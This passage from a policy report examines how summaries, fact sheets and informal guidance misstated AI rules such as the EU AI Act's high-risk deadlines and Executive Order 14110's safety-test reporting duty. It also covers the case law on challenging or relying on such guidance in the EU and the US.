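| 1 month | 2 July 2026 | Agreed, but not yet in force |

A company that needed only a month to comply could wait until the political outcome was clear, but one that needed six months had to decide much earlier. Large or complicated systems probably needed at least six months. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needing six months would save €50,000 by waiting, mainly because it would avoid redoing work once the official standards appeared. If the amendment failed, it would have to withdraw its product for a few months and lose €500,000. Waiting would have the lower expected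 cost if the company put the chance of failure below 10 per cent.

Waiting therefore made sense for companies that were confident about the vote, and the Commission gave them another reason to wait by missing its deadline for the guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It is hard to say how many slowed down, because a company has no reason to announce that it has stopped preparing for a law, and one that was late for other reasons could blame the Omnibus afterwards. The proposal clearly weakened the case for spending money early, but this is inferred from companies' incentives, not from what they did.

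#### Old dates and new dates

After the amendment, every summary that gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties was wrong. A company that still relies on one will prepare too early, which costs money but does not put it in breach. It was more dangerous to report the postponement too soon. Anyone who wrote in May 2026 that the EU "has postponed" the duties was describing a political agreement that would not become law for another 81 days. The American headlines about a rescission contained a similar error.

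The AI Act's transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, so "the AI Act has been delayed" is also too broad a summary. If a company with a customer-service chatbot heard only about a delay, it could have missed a duty that applied to it that summer.

### Who decided and who bore the risk

In both cases officials concluded that a rule was too burdensome and told companies so before they had changed it. The procedures were very different:

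| | AI Diffusion Rule | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | An under secretary at the Commerce Department | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Procedure | An instruction to staff and a press release, with a formal repeal 18 months later | An amending regulation |
| Position in the meantime | The rule stayed in force and its compliance date passed | The compliance date had not arrived |
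| Who could reverse the decision | The same official or a successor, without notice | Only the legislators |
| Risk for companies that relied on the announcement | A case within five years of each shipment | Being unprepared in August 2026 if the amendment failed |

The American method's one real advantage was speed. Exporters learned two days before the deadline that they would not have to comply in practice, and could stop spending money on a rule the government meant to abandon. European companies could not be sure until six days before their deadline, and by then many must have paid for preparations they could have put off for more than a year. A company that cares only about the next few months might reasonably prefer a quick promise from the regulator to a slow change in the law.

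But this speed left the American companies at legal risk for years, while nobody can prosecute a European company for missing a deadline that legislators had already moved. The suspension of the affiliates rule suggests that Commerce could have acted quickly and still given exporters legal certainty.

Suspending or postponing these rules affected more than companies. The Diffusion Rule was meant to keep advanced chips and model weights away from hostile governments, though its opponents thought it would harm American industry and alliances more than it helped security, and they may have been right. The high-risk duties in the EU's Act are meant to protect people such as job applicants and borrowers, who will now wait 16 months longer for them, but their elected representatives debated and voted on the delay. In the United States, Congress had no vote on whether to stop enforcing the export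 rule, and the policy was already a year old when GAO decided that Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

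## US executive orders and the fact sheets that describe them

Commerce used a press release to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which was binding. Most presidential action on AI starts with an executive order, which usually changes nothing for companies until an agency acts on it. The White House normally publishes a fact sheet with each order, and many people learn about the order from the fact sheet because it is shorter and sometimes comes out first.

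President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the government's official journal. Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 separate requirements in it, in Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023). (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.)

### Sharing safety test results

The best-known claim about the order comes from the White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The claim concerns foundation models, large, general models that developers can adapt to many uses, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The binding instruction is in section 4.2 of the order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

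| | Fact sheet | Section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies | The Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to require reports from companies |
| Which models | "any foundation model that poses a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health | Potential "dual-use foundation models". Until Commerce sets other conditions, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the data are mainly biological sequences |
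| Which tests | "all red-team safety tests" | Relevant tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance exists, any tests the company has run on four subjects |
| What else companies report | "other critical information" | Training plans, who holds the model's weights, security measures and large computing clusters |
| Statute | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act |
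| Effect on release | The measures "will ensure AI systems are safe" before companies make them public | None |

The two texts differ most on which models they cover. In the order, a dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and is very good at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or could easily become so. But at first, the compute threshold decided who had to report. By the estimate used earlier for the EU's thresholds, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is more than four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but less than half the order's threshold. The developer would have had nothing to report about such a model, however dangerous it was, although a reader of the fact sheet would have expected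 a dangerous model to be reported.

"All" tests was also too broad. The interim terms required companies to report results only from tests related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for discriminatory outputs, but a company did not have to report the results of tests for racial bias under the interim terms. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests either.

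Of the White House's promises, the one about safety before release has the least support in section 4.2. Test results might have alerted officials to a dangerous model, but the section gave them no power to stop its release and set no reporting deadline before release.

The White House did name the right statute, and its statement that the order "will require" companies to report correctly suggests a further step. A one-sentence summary can't include every threshold, but "the largest future models" would have been about as short as "any foundation model" and much more accurate.

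#### How the press repeated it

Journalists passed on the fact sheet's claims and sometimes added to them:

- Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that developers of risky models "must reveal the safety results to U.S. agencies", and attributed this to the order.
- Michigan Public (2023) told its audience that companies had to share the results before releasing their systems.
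- Good Morning America reported that after a worrying test the government could force a company to improve a product or "abandon a given initiative". Section 4.2 contains no such power. The same report quotes the White House's promise about safety before release, which may be where the idea came from.

Axios ran a more careful headline, *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023). The reporter had only the fact sheet, since the President had not yet signed the order, but the word "some" described the order's scope correctly.

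The opposite mistake is possible too. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government "rather than the private sector". This is fair for the order as a whole, but an AI developer who relied on the entry could have missed section 4.2.

#### The statute behind the order

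The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to provide it can be fined or imprisoned.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that parts of the order exceeded this statute. It said that Congress gave "national defense" a limited meaning, and that earlier presidents had used the Act to address tangible supply and production problems, not to regulate a technology. BIS, the Commerce bureau behind the AI Diffusion Rule, in effect answered this argument when it later proposed a reporting rule. It said that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the most capable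 models were available, reliable and secure.

BIS has the better argument on collecting information, since Congress expressly authorised industry studies. But repeated reports on whether a model can copy itself look more like safety regulation than a survey of suppliers. No court seems to have settled the question before the order ended.

### A survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. Three days later, the White House (2024) announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports: "These companies now must share this information on the most powerful AI systems."

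That was true of the companies that received the survey. But section 4.2 called for information "on an ongoing basis", and BIS did not propose a permanent reporting system until 11 September 2024, in Federal Register (2024). Under the proposal, a company would have told BIS every quarter about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from BIS.

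A company that decided in March to start a large training run in September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, more than three months before training began. The company would then have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours or so a year. It also acknowledged that the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". So when the White House wrote in January about "the most powerful AI systems", the duty may have applied mainly to companies' plans and to few or no finished models.

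Even the agency carrying out the order misdescribed it. In its proposed rule, BIS wrote that section 4.2 required it to collect four kinds of information, but only the first three are in the order. BIS added the fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. It could argue that the Defense Production Act let it ask for more, but it attributed the addition to the President. A company that read only the proposed rule would have had no reason to doubt that the order required all four.

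Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS never issued a final rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through another order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a future president could order a new survey without asking Congress.

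The January 2024 fact sheet is still online, on an archived copy of the Biden White House's website. A banner labels the material historical and "frozen in time" but doesn't mention that the order was revoked. Someone who arrives from a search engine can still read that companies "now must share" their test results. The Stanford researchers' online tracker of the order is clearer, with the date of the revocation in a notice at the top.

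On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a narrower order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain models before release, but do not have to. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order expressly rules out licensing or advance approval. Biden's order had not introduced either, although some readers of the 2023 coverage must have thought it had.

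### Checking the claims of completion

The White House announced at every milestone that agencies had met their deadlines. It said this about the 90-day actions in January 2024 and, in a later fact sheet, about the 270-day actions in July (White House, 2024). On the order's first anniversary, it put the total number of actions at "more than one hundred", according to Axios (2024).

According to the January fact sheet, the agencies had "reported" that they were finished. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) says the White House "confirmed" this. But the White House was passing on what agencies had told it about their own work, and nobody outside the government had confirmed the claim.

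#### The Stanford studies

A team at Stanford then tried to check the claims. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), the researchers matched the actions in the January fact sheet to individual requirements in the order and looked for other public evidence up to 8 February 2024. They sorted the requirements into three groups:

- "Implemented" meant that they had found enough evidence of full implementation apart from the fact sheet, such as an agency's announcement or independent reporting.
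- "In progress" meant that the work was partial, unclear or never-ending.
- "Not verifiably implemented" meant that they had found no conclusive evidence.

| Requirements the White House presented as completed | Total | Implemented | In progress | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due within 90 days | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Due later, or without a deadline | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The researchers summarised the same data in two ways. In their February 2024 article, they reported a 90 per cent success rate because 19 of the 21 requirements due had at least made progress. Their later overview page, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, reported that they could confirm the implementation of only 11 of the 21, or 52 per cent. Both figures are correct, but 52 per cent is the fairer comparison with the White House's claim of completion.

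The researchers repeated the exercise after 180 days. By then 69 requirements, including the first 21, had come due. The researchers could confirm 49 of them, or 71 per cent.

Homeland Security had a good reason not to publish agencies' assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure, since they could have helped an attacker. Other gaps in the evidence are harder to excuse. The Department of Transportation had supposedly set up a new AI working group, but the researchers found no evidence of it outside the fact sheet.

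Section 4.2 shows how the method worked in a difficult case, the reporting duty. The Stanford HAI tracker records that the White House called the duty "Implemented", while the researchers rated it "In progress". They had found a public statement by the Commerce Secretary about a survey, but not which companies had to answer it. BIS's proposed rule later gave the survey's date, which showed that Commerce had acted on time. The rule also showed that the researchers were right to call the work unfinished, because the permanent system was still a proposal.

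The Stanford figures therefore measure what the public could verify, which is less than what agencies did. The check was also not fully independent, because an agency's own announcement could count as evidence.

Even a verified action may have changed little for anyone outside the government. The order required Commerce to propose a rule under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained very large models. Commerce did so within the deadline, so the White House could correctly call the action complete, but the proposal placed no new duty on cloud companies. A reader who heard that agencies had completed every action could easily have assumed that the new protections were in force.

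Still, agencies seem to have taken this order more seriously than earlier ones. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 86 per cent of the larger agencies had filed the plans or statements that a White House memorandum required in 2024. Under an AI order from Trump's first term, 12 per cent of the agencies covered had published their plans. The comparison is rough because the agencies and the tasks differed. But because the Biden White House published its claims line by line, with dates, outsiders could at least check them.

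### The order on state AI laws

Trump tried to reduce state regulation of AI with an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained that 50 different state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

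The President's example of the second complaint was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results". The law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. It did not mention false results. His statement is an opponent's prediction about the law's effects, which might come true for some systems, rather than a description of what the law requires.

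In the order he gave instructions to several parts of the government:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered too burdensome, and to set conditions that would deny states with such laws part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
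- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a policy statement on when state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override many state AI laws, but not, for example, those that protect children.

None of these instructions repeals a state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order can override a state statute only if the Constitution or Congress has given the President that power. The President needed to ask for a bill because Congress had not passed one.

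The task force can win only by persuading a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is a serious obstacle to the argument that states are regulating beyond their borders. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. A law that discriminates against companies from other states would be easier to challenge.

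An FTC policy statement would carry even less weight in court, because it would only be guidance. The broadband money could have more practical effect, because a state might weaken its own law to keep the funding. The state's legislators, not the President, would then be changing the law.

Some news reports nevertheless announced that Trump had blocked state AI laws. A company that believed them and stopped complying would have risked enforcement by state attorneys general, who do not answer to the President. In the decision model above, the order barely changed p, the chance of an inquiry, for a company subject to such a law. The US Attorney General set up the task force in January 2026, but any lawsuit it brings will suspend a state law only if a judge orders it. To find out whether a state duty still applies, a company has to look beyond the order for a court ruling, an amendment by the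 state or a new act of Congress.

### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) called this a rebranding, which is accurate, because the order did not change the legal definition. Only Congress can change that definition, which is in the U.S. Code and describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

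The name "Super Intelligence" could still mislead people about which systems a rule covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds, but the statutory definition includes much simpler software. If an agency published advice on "Super Intelligence" in hiring, a small employer with a program that sorts CVs might reasonably think the advice did not apply. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noticed this problem and told readers of *AISN #83*, an AI safety newsletter, that the term simply refers to AI.

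### The White House Accord

The same day, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social network, Truth Social. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it, promising internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

Most reports made clear that the accord was voluntary. Mascellino (2026) used the word in his summary for *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, as did the AI-generated bullet points above The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) put the terms most bluntly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

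The accord originally had no dates. The White House added them on 3 December 2026 in a post on X, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company promised | What would be enough to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team of any size |
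| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract, with no date for finishing the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Standards that the company may have written itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check whether the company is complying | An attempt to arrange the meeting |

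The third column is a minimal reading of the commitments as Stan lists them, and companies may well do more. But the dates make the accord look firmer than its content justifies. On 1 January, outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether anyone has audited anything. The headline of Stan's article also goes too far in having the auditors "monitor model safety", a task her list assigns to the internal team.

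Companies still have reasons to keep these promises. They depend on the government for contracts, export licences and permission to build data centres, and the President supported faster data centre construction at the same event. A similar continuing relationship leads American banks to follow their examiners' guidance. This pressure works only as long as the administration cares about the accord, and it gives the public no way to complain if a company ignores the accord.

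#### What would make it enforceable

The most reliable method would be a statute or a binding rule under one. In September the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An agency would need authority from Congress to issue that regulation. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act's safety duties apply to companies whether or not they sign the code. The accord has no comparable federal statute behind it.

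Some existing laws could enforce parts of it:

- **Contracts.** An agency that buys AI could require the supplier to complete an audit by a certain date. A supplier that failed to do so would be in breach, but only towards the agency.
- **The ban on deceptive practices.** If a company told its customers that an outside auditor had checked its models and this was false, the FTC could sue. A company that had promised only to "aim" for a board meeting would be much harder to accuse of deception.
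- **The Defense Production Act.** Commerce could demand the auditors' reports, much as it demanded test results in 2024. It would face the Mercatus Center's objection again, and a power to collect reports would not oblige a company to fix the problems they described.

The promises would also need more detail, whichever law enforced them. A court can hardly decide whether a company has broken a duty to be audited without knowing what the auditor must examine, by which standard and by when, and how independent the auditor must be. The reporting duty in Biden's order was narrow, but unlike the accord's list of dates, it specified which models counted and what companies had to report about them.

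### Guidance that disappeared

Agencies can also change what people know about a law by deleting their own explanations of it. In late January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, removed two documents about AI from its website. One, from 2022, explained how hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, for instance by rejecting people who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. The other, from 2023, explained how Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin, applies to software that selects workers.

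Both statutes stayed in force. In the 2023 document, the EEOC had warned employers that they could be responsible for discrimination by a tool even if another company had developed it, and that an impact ratio above 0.8 does not prove a tool is lawful. The employer in the New York City example, whose tool had a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, would have needed the second warning. After the removal, such an employer could still find the 0.8 rule of thumb on many vendors' pages but could no longer find the EEOC's caution about it.

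The FTC also removed posts about AI during 2025, including "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" and "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". The first discussed the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which did not change. The second was fairly favourable to models that anyone can download, as was the Trump administration, so the post's removal is weak evidence that the agency had changed its position on them.

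New leaders are entitled to withdraw guidance they disagree with. Leaving it online could also mislead companies about what the agency now plans to enforce, because in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Hiring software often discriminates this way. But employers can't tell from a deleted page whether the agency has changed its reading of the law, changed its priorities or merely tidied its website. The agency could have made the reason clear by leaving the old document up with a notice explaining when and why it was withdrawn.

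Large employers' lawyers kept copies of the documents and knew that the statutes still applied. A small business that had relied on the EEOC's explanation could more easily conclude that its duty ended when the EEOC removed the page. Workers can also bring cases themselves, whatever the EEOC's priorities are. In May 2025, four months after the EEOC removed its guidance, a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide claim against the software company Workday to proceed. The claim alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against applicants over 40.

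## Challenging, relying on and correcting informal statements

The EEOC withdrew its advice on hiring software by editing a website. It is much harder for a company to get a court to strike down an agency's advice, because courts in the EU and the United States mostly review measures that have legal effects.

### Challenging guidance in the EU

Article 263 of the EU treaty lets companies and governments ask the EU's courts to annul a measure, but not a recommendation or an opinion. In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, relied on two European Commission recommendations from the 1960s to argue that his hand condition should be recognised as an occupational disease. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a recommendation cannot give anyone enforceable rights, but that national courts must take it into consideration,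 especially when it supplements binding EU law. A judge may therefore reject the Commission's reading after considering it.

Belgium directly challenged a 2014 Commission recommendation on online gambling, calling it a "hidden directive". In *Kingdom of Belgium v European Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to hear the challenge. It held that the treaty gives EU institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade", separate from the power to bind. The court left an exception for a text that is a recommendation only in name, but the gambling text did not qualify because the Commission had mostly used non-mandatory wording and had expressly left member states free to regulate gambling.

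The French Banking Federation found an indirect route. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products, and in September 2017 the French banking regulator announced that it complied with them. The federation asked France's Conseil d'État to annul the announcement, arguing that the EBA had exceeded its powers. The French court referred the question to Luxembourg, and in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021) the judges held that:

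- nobody can ask the EU's courts to annul such guidelines directly, because they do not bind
- a national court hearing a genuine dispute can still ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid
- EU law does not require the claimant to show that the guidelines concern it directly and individually
- the Court must check strictly whether the agency stayed within its powers, even though the guidelines do not bind.

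The judges noted that such guidelines can lead regulators to press banks to change their practices significantly. The Court still upheld the guidelines against the federation's challenge, according to ACPR's *The Court of Justice of the European Union validates the European Banking* (2021). The federation later brought another case against EBA guidelines, but the Conseil d'État did not refer it to the Court, according to Quelhas's *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*. Such a challenge did succeed in March 2021, when the Court declared an EBA recommendation invalid for the first time, in a case from Bulgaria.

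#### Meta's action against the European Data Protection Board

In April 2024 the Board issued an opinion on "consent or pay" models, in which users of a large online platform either accept tracking for advertising or pay a fee. It wrote that in most cases a platform offering only those two choices would not obtain valid consent. Meta, which used such a model, sued to annul the opinion and sought damages.

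In *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd contre Comité européen de la protection des données* (2025), the General Court of the European Union dismissed Meta's action against an opinion of the European Data Protection Board. The court noted that the Board had repeatedly called for case-by-case assessment, and that the GDPR gives no particular authority to the Board's opinions on general questions. The Board could later impose the same view on a national regulator, but only that later decision would be binding. Meta argued that the Irish regulator had already said it felt obliged to take the opinion into account. The court answered that a duty to cooperate cannot make a non-binding text binding, and that if Meta or the regulator followed the opinion, it would do so voluntarily.

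This reasoning is consistent with the earlier cases, but the phrase "of their own accord" does not fit what Parrillo's interviewees said about regulators' influence. Barczentewicz, in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, objects that the Board's guidance "easily becomes the law in action". Meta appealed in July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025), and the appeal still seems to be pending.

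A company has a better chance of challenging the Board once the Board makes a binding decision. In 2021 such a decision led the Irish regulator to fine WhatsApp €225 million. The General Court ruled that WhatsApp could challenge only the Irish fine, in a national court. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) because the Irish regulator had no discretion to change the Board's findings.

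A company that disagrees with the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI would probably have to do as the French banks did and challenge a national measure based on them. The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no national measure to challenge, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for these models. The developer would have to ignore the guidelines, wait for a Commission decision against it and challenge that decision. It would incur the cost of an inquiry, i in the decision model above, before any judge reviewed the guidance.

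### Challenging guidance in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to review "final agency action", the test that Commerce cited in its dispute with the Government Accountability Office. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the action must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences.

In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court in Washington found that guidance could meet that test. A 1998 EPA document on how often factories and power plants must monitor their emissions ended with a disclaimer that it was not final action. The judges gave more weight to how the agency used the document. They reasoned that guidance is binding in practice if officials treat it as controlling and lead companies and state authorities to believe that a permit will be invalid unless it follows the guidance. The court set the whole document aside.

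Fourteen years later, in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy*, the same court refused to review EPA guidance on permits for coal mines. It accepted that companies might feel pressure to conform, but held that they and the state authorities remained legally free to ignore the text. An agency can therefore reduce the risk of review by writing "may" instead of "must" and telling its staff to consider alternatives. The Board's case-by-case wording similarly helped it against Meta.

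Since the Supreme Court's 2024 judgment in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, although a careful and consistent agency reading may still persuade them. For the previous 40 years, under *Chevron* deference, they had accepted an agency's reading of such a statute if it was reasonable.

*Loper Bright* changes less for guidance than it seems to, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000) that informal readings, such as opinion letters and agency manuals, do not receive *Chevron* deference. The separate doctrine of deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations survives, as narrowed by *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). *Loper Bright* probably lowers q, the regulator's chance of winning, but does not change the cost of the inquiry.

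### Relying on a statement in the EU

A company that has followed an informal statement may later need it as a defence. EU law protects "legitimate expectations", but only "precise assurances" from the competent authority can create them. Schenker and 30 other companies belonged to an Austrian group of freight forwarders that agreed on prices. In 1996 an Austrian court had classified the group as a minor cartel, which Austrian law allowed, and a specialist law firm agreed. In *Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, Bundeskartellanwalt v Schenker & Co. and Others* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither the court's decision nor the law firm's advice protected the companies from a fine under EU competition law. A lawyer can never give such assurances, and national authorities had no power to declare that a company had not broken the EU rules.

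The Advocate General, who advises the judges, had proposed a more forgiving test that considered whether the company acted in good faith and whether the decision it relied on was manifestly wrong, according to European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013). The judges instead asked whether the company could have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, regardless of whether it knew the conduct was illegal. They applied a similar test to GDPR fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), so the strict approach extends beyond cartels.

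A published policy gives better protection against the authority that issued it. Expedia and the French railway company SNCF had set up a joint travel agency, and Expedia argued that their market shares were below the thresholds in a Commission notice on minor agreements. The notice bound the Commission, since departing from it could breach equal treatment and legitimate expectations, as JD Supra explains. But a national authority could still act against an agreement below the thresholds, according to the ruling in *Expedia* (2013).

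### Relying on a statement in the United States

American courts very rarely use estoppel to hold the government to an official's mistaken statement. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing it. Staff gave him an out-of-date form. He worked extra hours as a bus driver, exceeded the current limit and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the mistake could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. The Court has left open whether estoppel against the government could ever succeed, but it would be risky for a company to rely on it.

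Fair notice is a more promising defence against penalties. Under this principle, an agency may not punish someone who could not have known what it required. General Electric used the defence after the EPA fined it $25,000 over its method for disposing of toxic chemicals. In 1995 an appeals court accepted the EPA's reading of the regulation but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have identified that reading in advance. A company that did what the agency's website recommended would have an even stronger argument, but it would have to change its conduct once it knew the correct reading.

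Congress has sometimes gone further. Under the Civil Rights Act, an employer that relied in good faith on a written interpretation or opinion of the EEOC has a defence, even against a worker's lawsuit, if a court later rejects that interpretation or opinion. The EEOC's regulations limit this defence to a few formal types of document, so the AI pages that the agency deleted would probably not have qualified.

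#### The tax authority's policy

The IRS used to maintain that taxpayers could not rely on its FAQs to avoid penalties, according to Steptoe's *IRS announces new FAQs process and guidance*. The IRS (2021) changed its position in October 2021. If an FAQ turns out to be wrong, the law still determines how much tax is due, but a taxpayer who relied on the FAQ reasonably and in good faith has a defence against penalties for negligence and other inaccuracies. The policy also covers FAQs the IRS had already published and those it later changes.

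Suppose someone follows a mistaken FAQ and underpays their tax by $5,000. The usual penalty for an inaccurate return is 20 per cent of the underpayment, or $1,000. Under the policy, the taxpayer still owes the $5,000, with interest, but should not have to pay the $1,000.

The IRS described this protection in two ways in the same news release. In the notice it planned to add to FAQs, it promised that such a taxpayer "will not be subject to" a penalty. In its general overview, it first wrote that reliance "will be considered", then that the taxpayer must show good faith and reasonableness. Eversheds Sutherland's *IRS updates process for FAQs on new tax legislation* also found that the release and a separate statement on the IRS website "are not identical". A binding Treasury regulation contains the underlying defence, so taxpayers do not depend entirely on the news release. The policy does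 not help people who overpaid tax because they followed an overly strict FAQ.

### A firm that followed a lenient answer

Suppose the Commission writes in a Q&A that software for ranking job applicants is not high-risk. A company that sells such software therefore skips the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data and human oversight. In 2030 the Court of Justice holds that such software has been high-risk all along.

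The Court's interpretations normally apply from the date the rule took effect, so the company has been in breach since December 2027. Its protection depends on who brings the case.

The national authority that enforces the high-risk duties did not write the Q&A, and *Expedia* suggests that the Commission's text does not bind that authority. A general answer with a disclaimer is also unlikely to count as a precise assurance. The company has a better argument about the size of the fine, because Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. Following an official answer is good evidence of care, so the authority might well impose a small fine or none.

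**The Commission.** If the company instead developed a general-purpose model and the Q&A concerned the duties of such developers, the Commission would have written the answer and would also be imposing the fine. The reasoning in *Expedia* would then help the company, though less than if it had relied on a formal notice, since the Commission can revise a Q&A at any time.

The AI Act gives individuals no general right to damages, so a rejected job applicant would more likely sue the employer for discrimination. The Q&A would be no defence to that claim, because the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination does not depend on fault. The applicant would still have to establish discrimination, since breaching an AI Act duty is not enough. The employer might then try to recover its losses from the software company under their contract. In a negligence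 claim under national law, the Q&A could help the company show that it had acted reasonably.

The company would probably not get compensation from the Commission either. In Meta's case, the General Court rejected the damages claim partly because any loss would come from Meta's own choice or a later binding decision, not from the opinion. A company that chose to follow a lenient Q&A would face the same argument.

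Article 57 of the AI Act gives firmer protection to companies that test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a programme supervised by a national authority. Such a company cannot receive an administrative fine under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for harm to third parties. The article settles in advance the question that the company in the example would have to argue. It also divides the risk sensibly, because the regulator cannot fine a company for following its bad advice, and anyone injured can still claim compensation.

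### Ways to correct a summary

Protection for people who relied on a bad summary does not improve the summary. Authorities already use some remedies for that, while others are only proposals:

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Dated and archived versions | In use at the IRS since 2021, for some FAQs |
| Links from each sentence to the article | Mostly a proposal; many official pages link only to the whole law |
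| Warnings where a summary simplifies | Proposed |
| Public comment on drafts | In use at the FDA and the European Commission; a legal duty in the Netherlands since September 2026, where appropriate |
| Published decision trees | Proposed |
| A duty to answer questions | US law since 1996, for small businesses; a weaker version in the AI Act |

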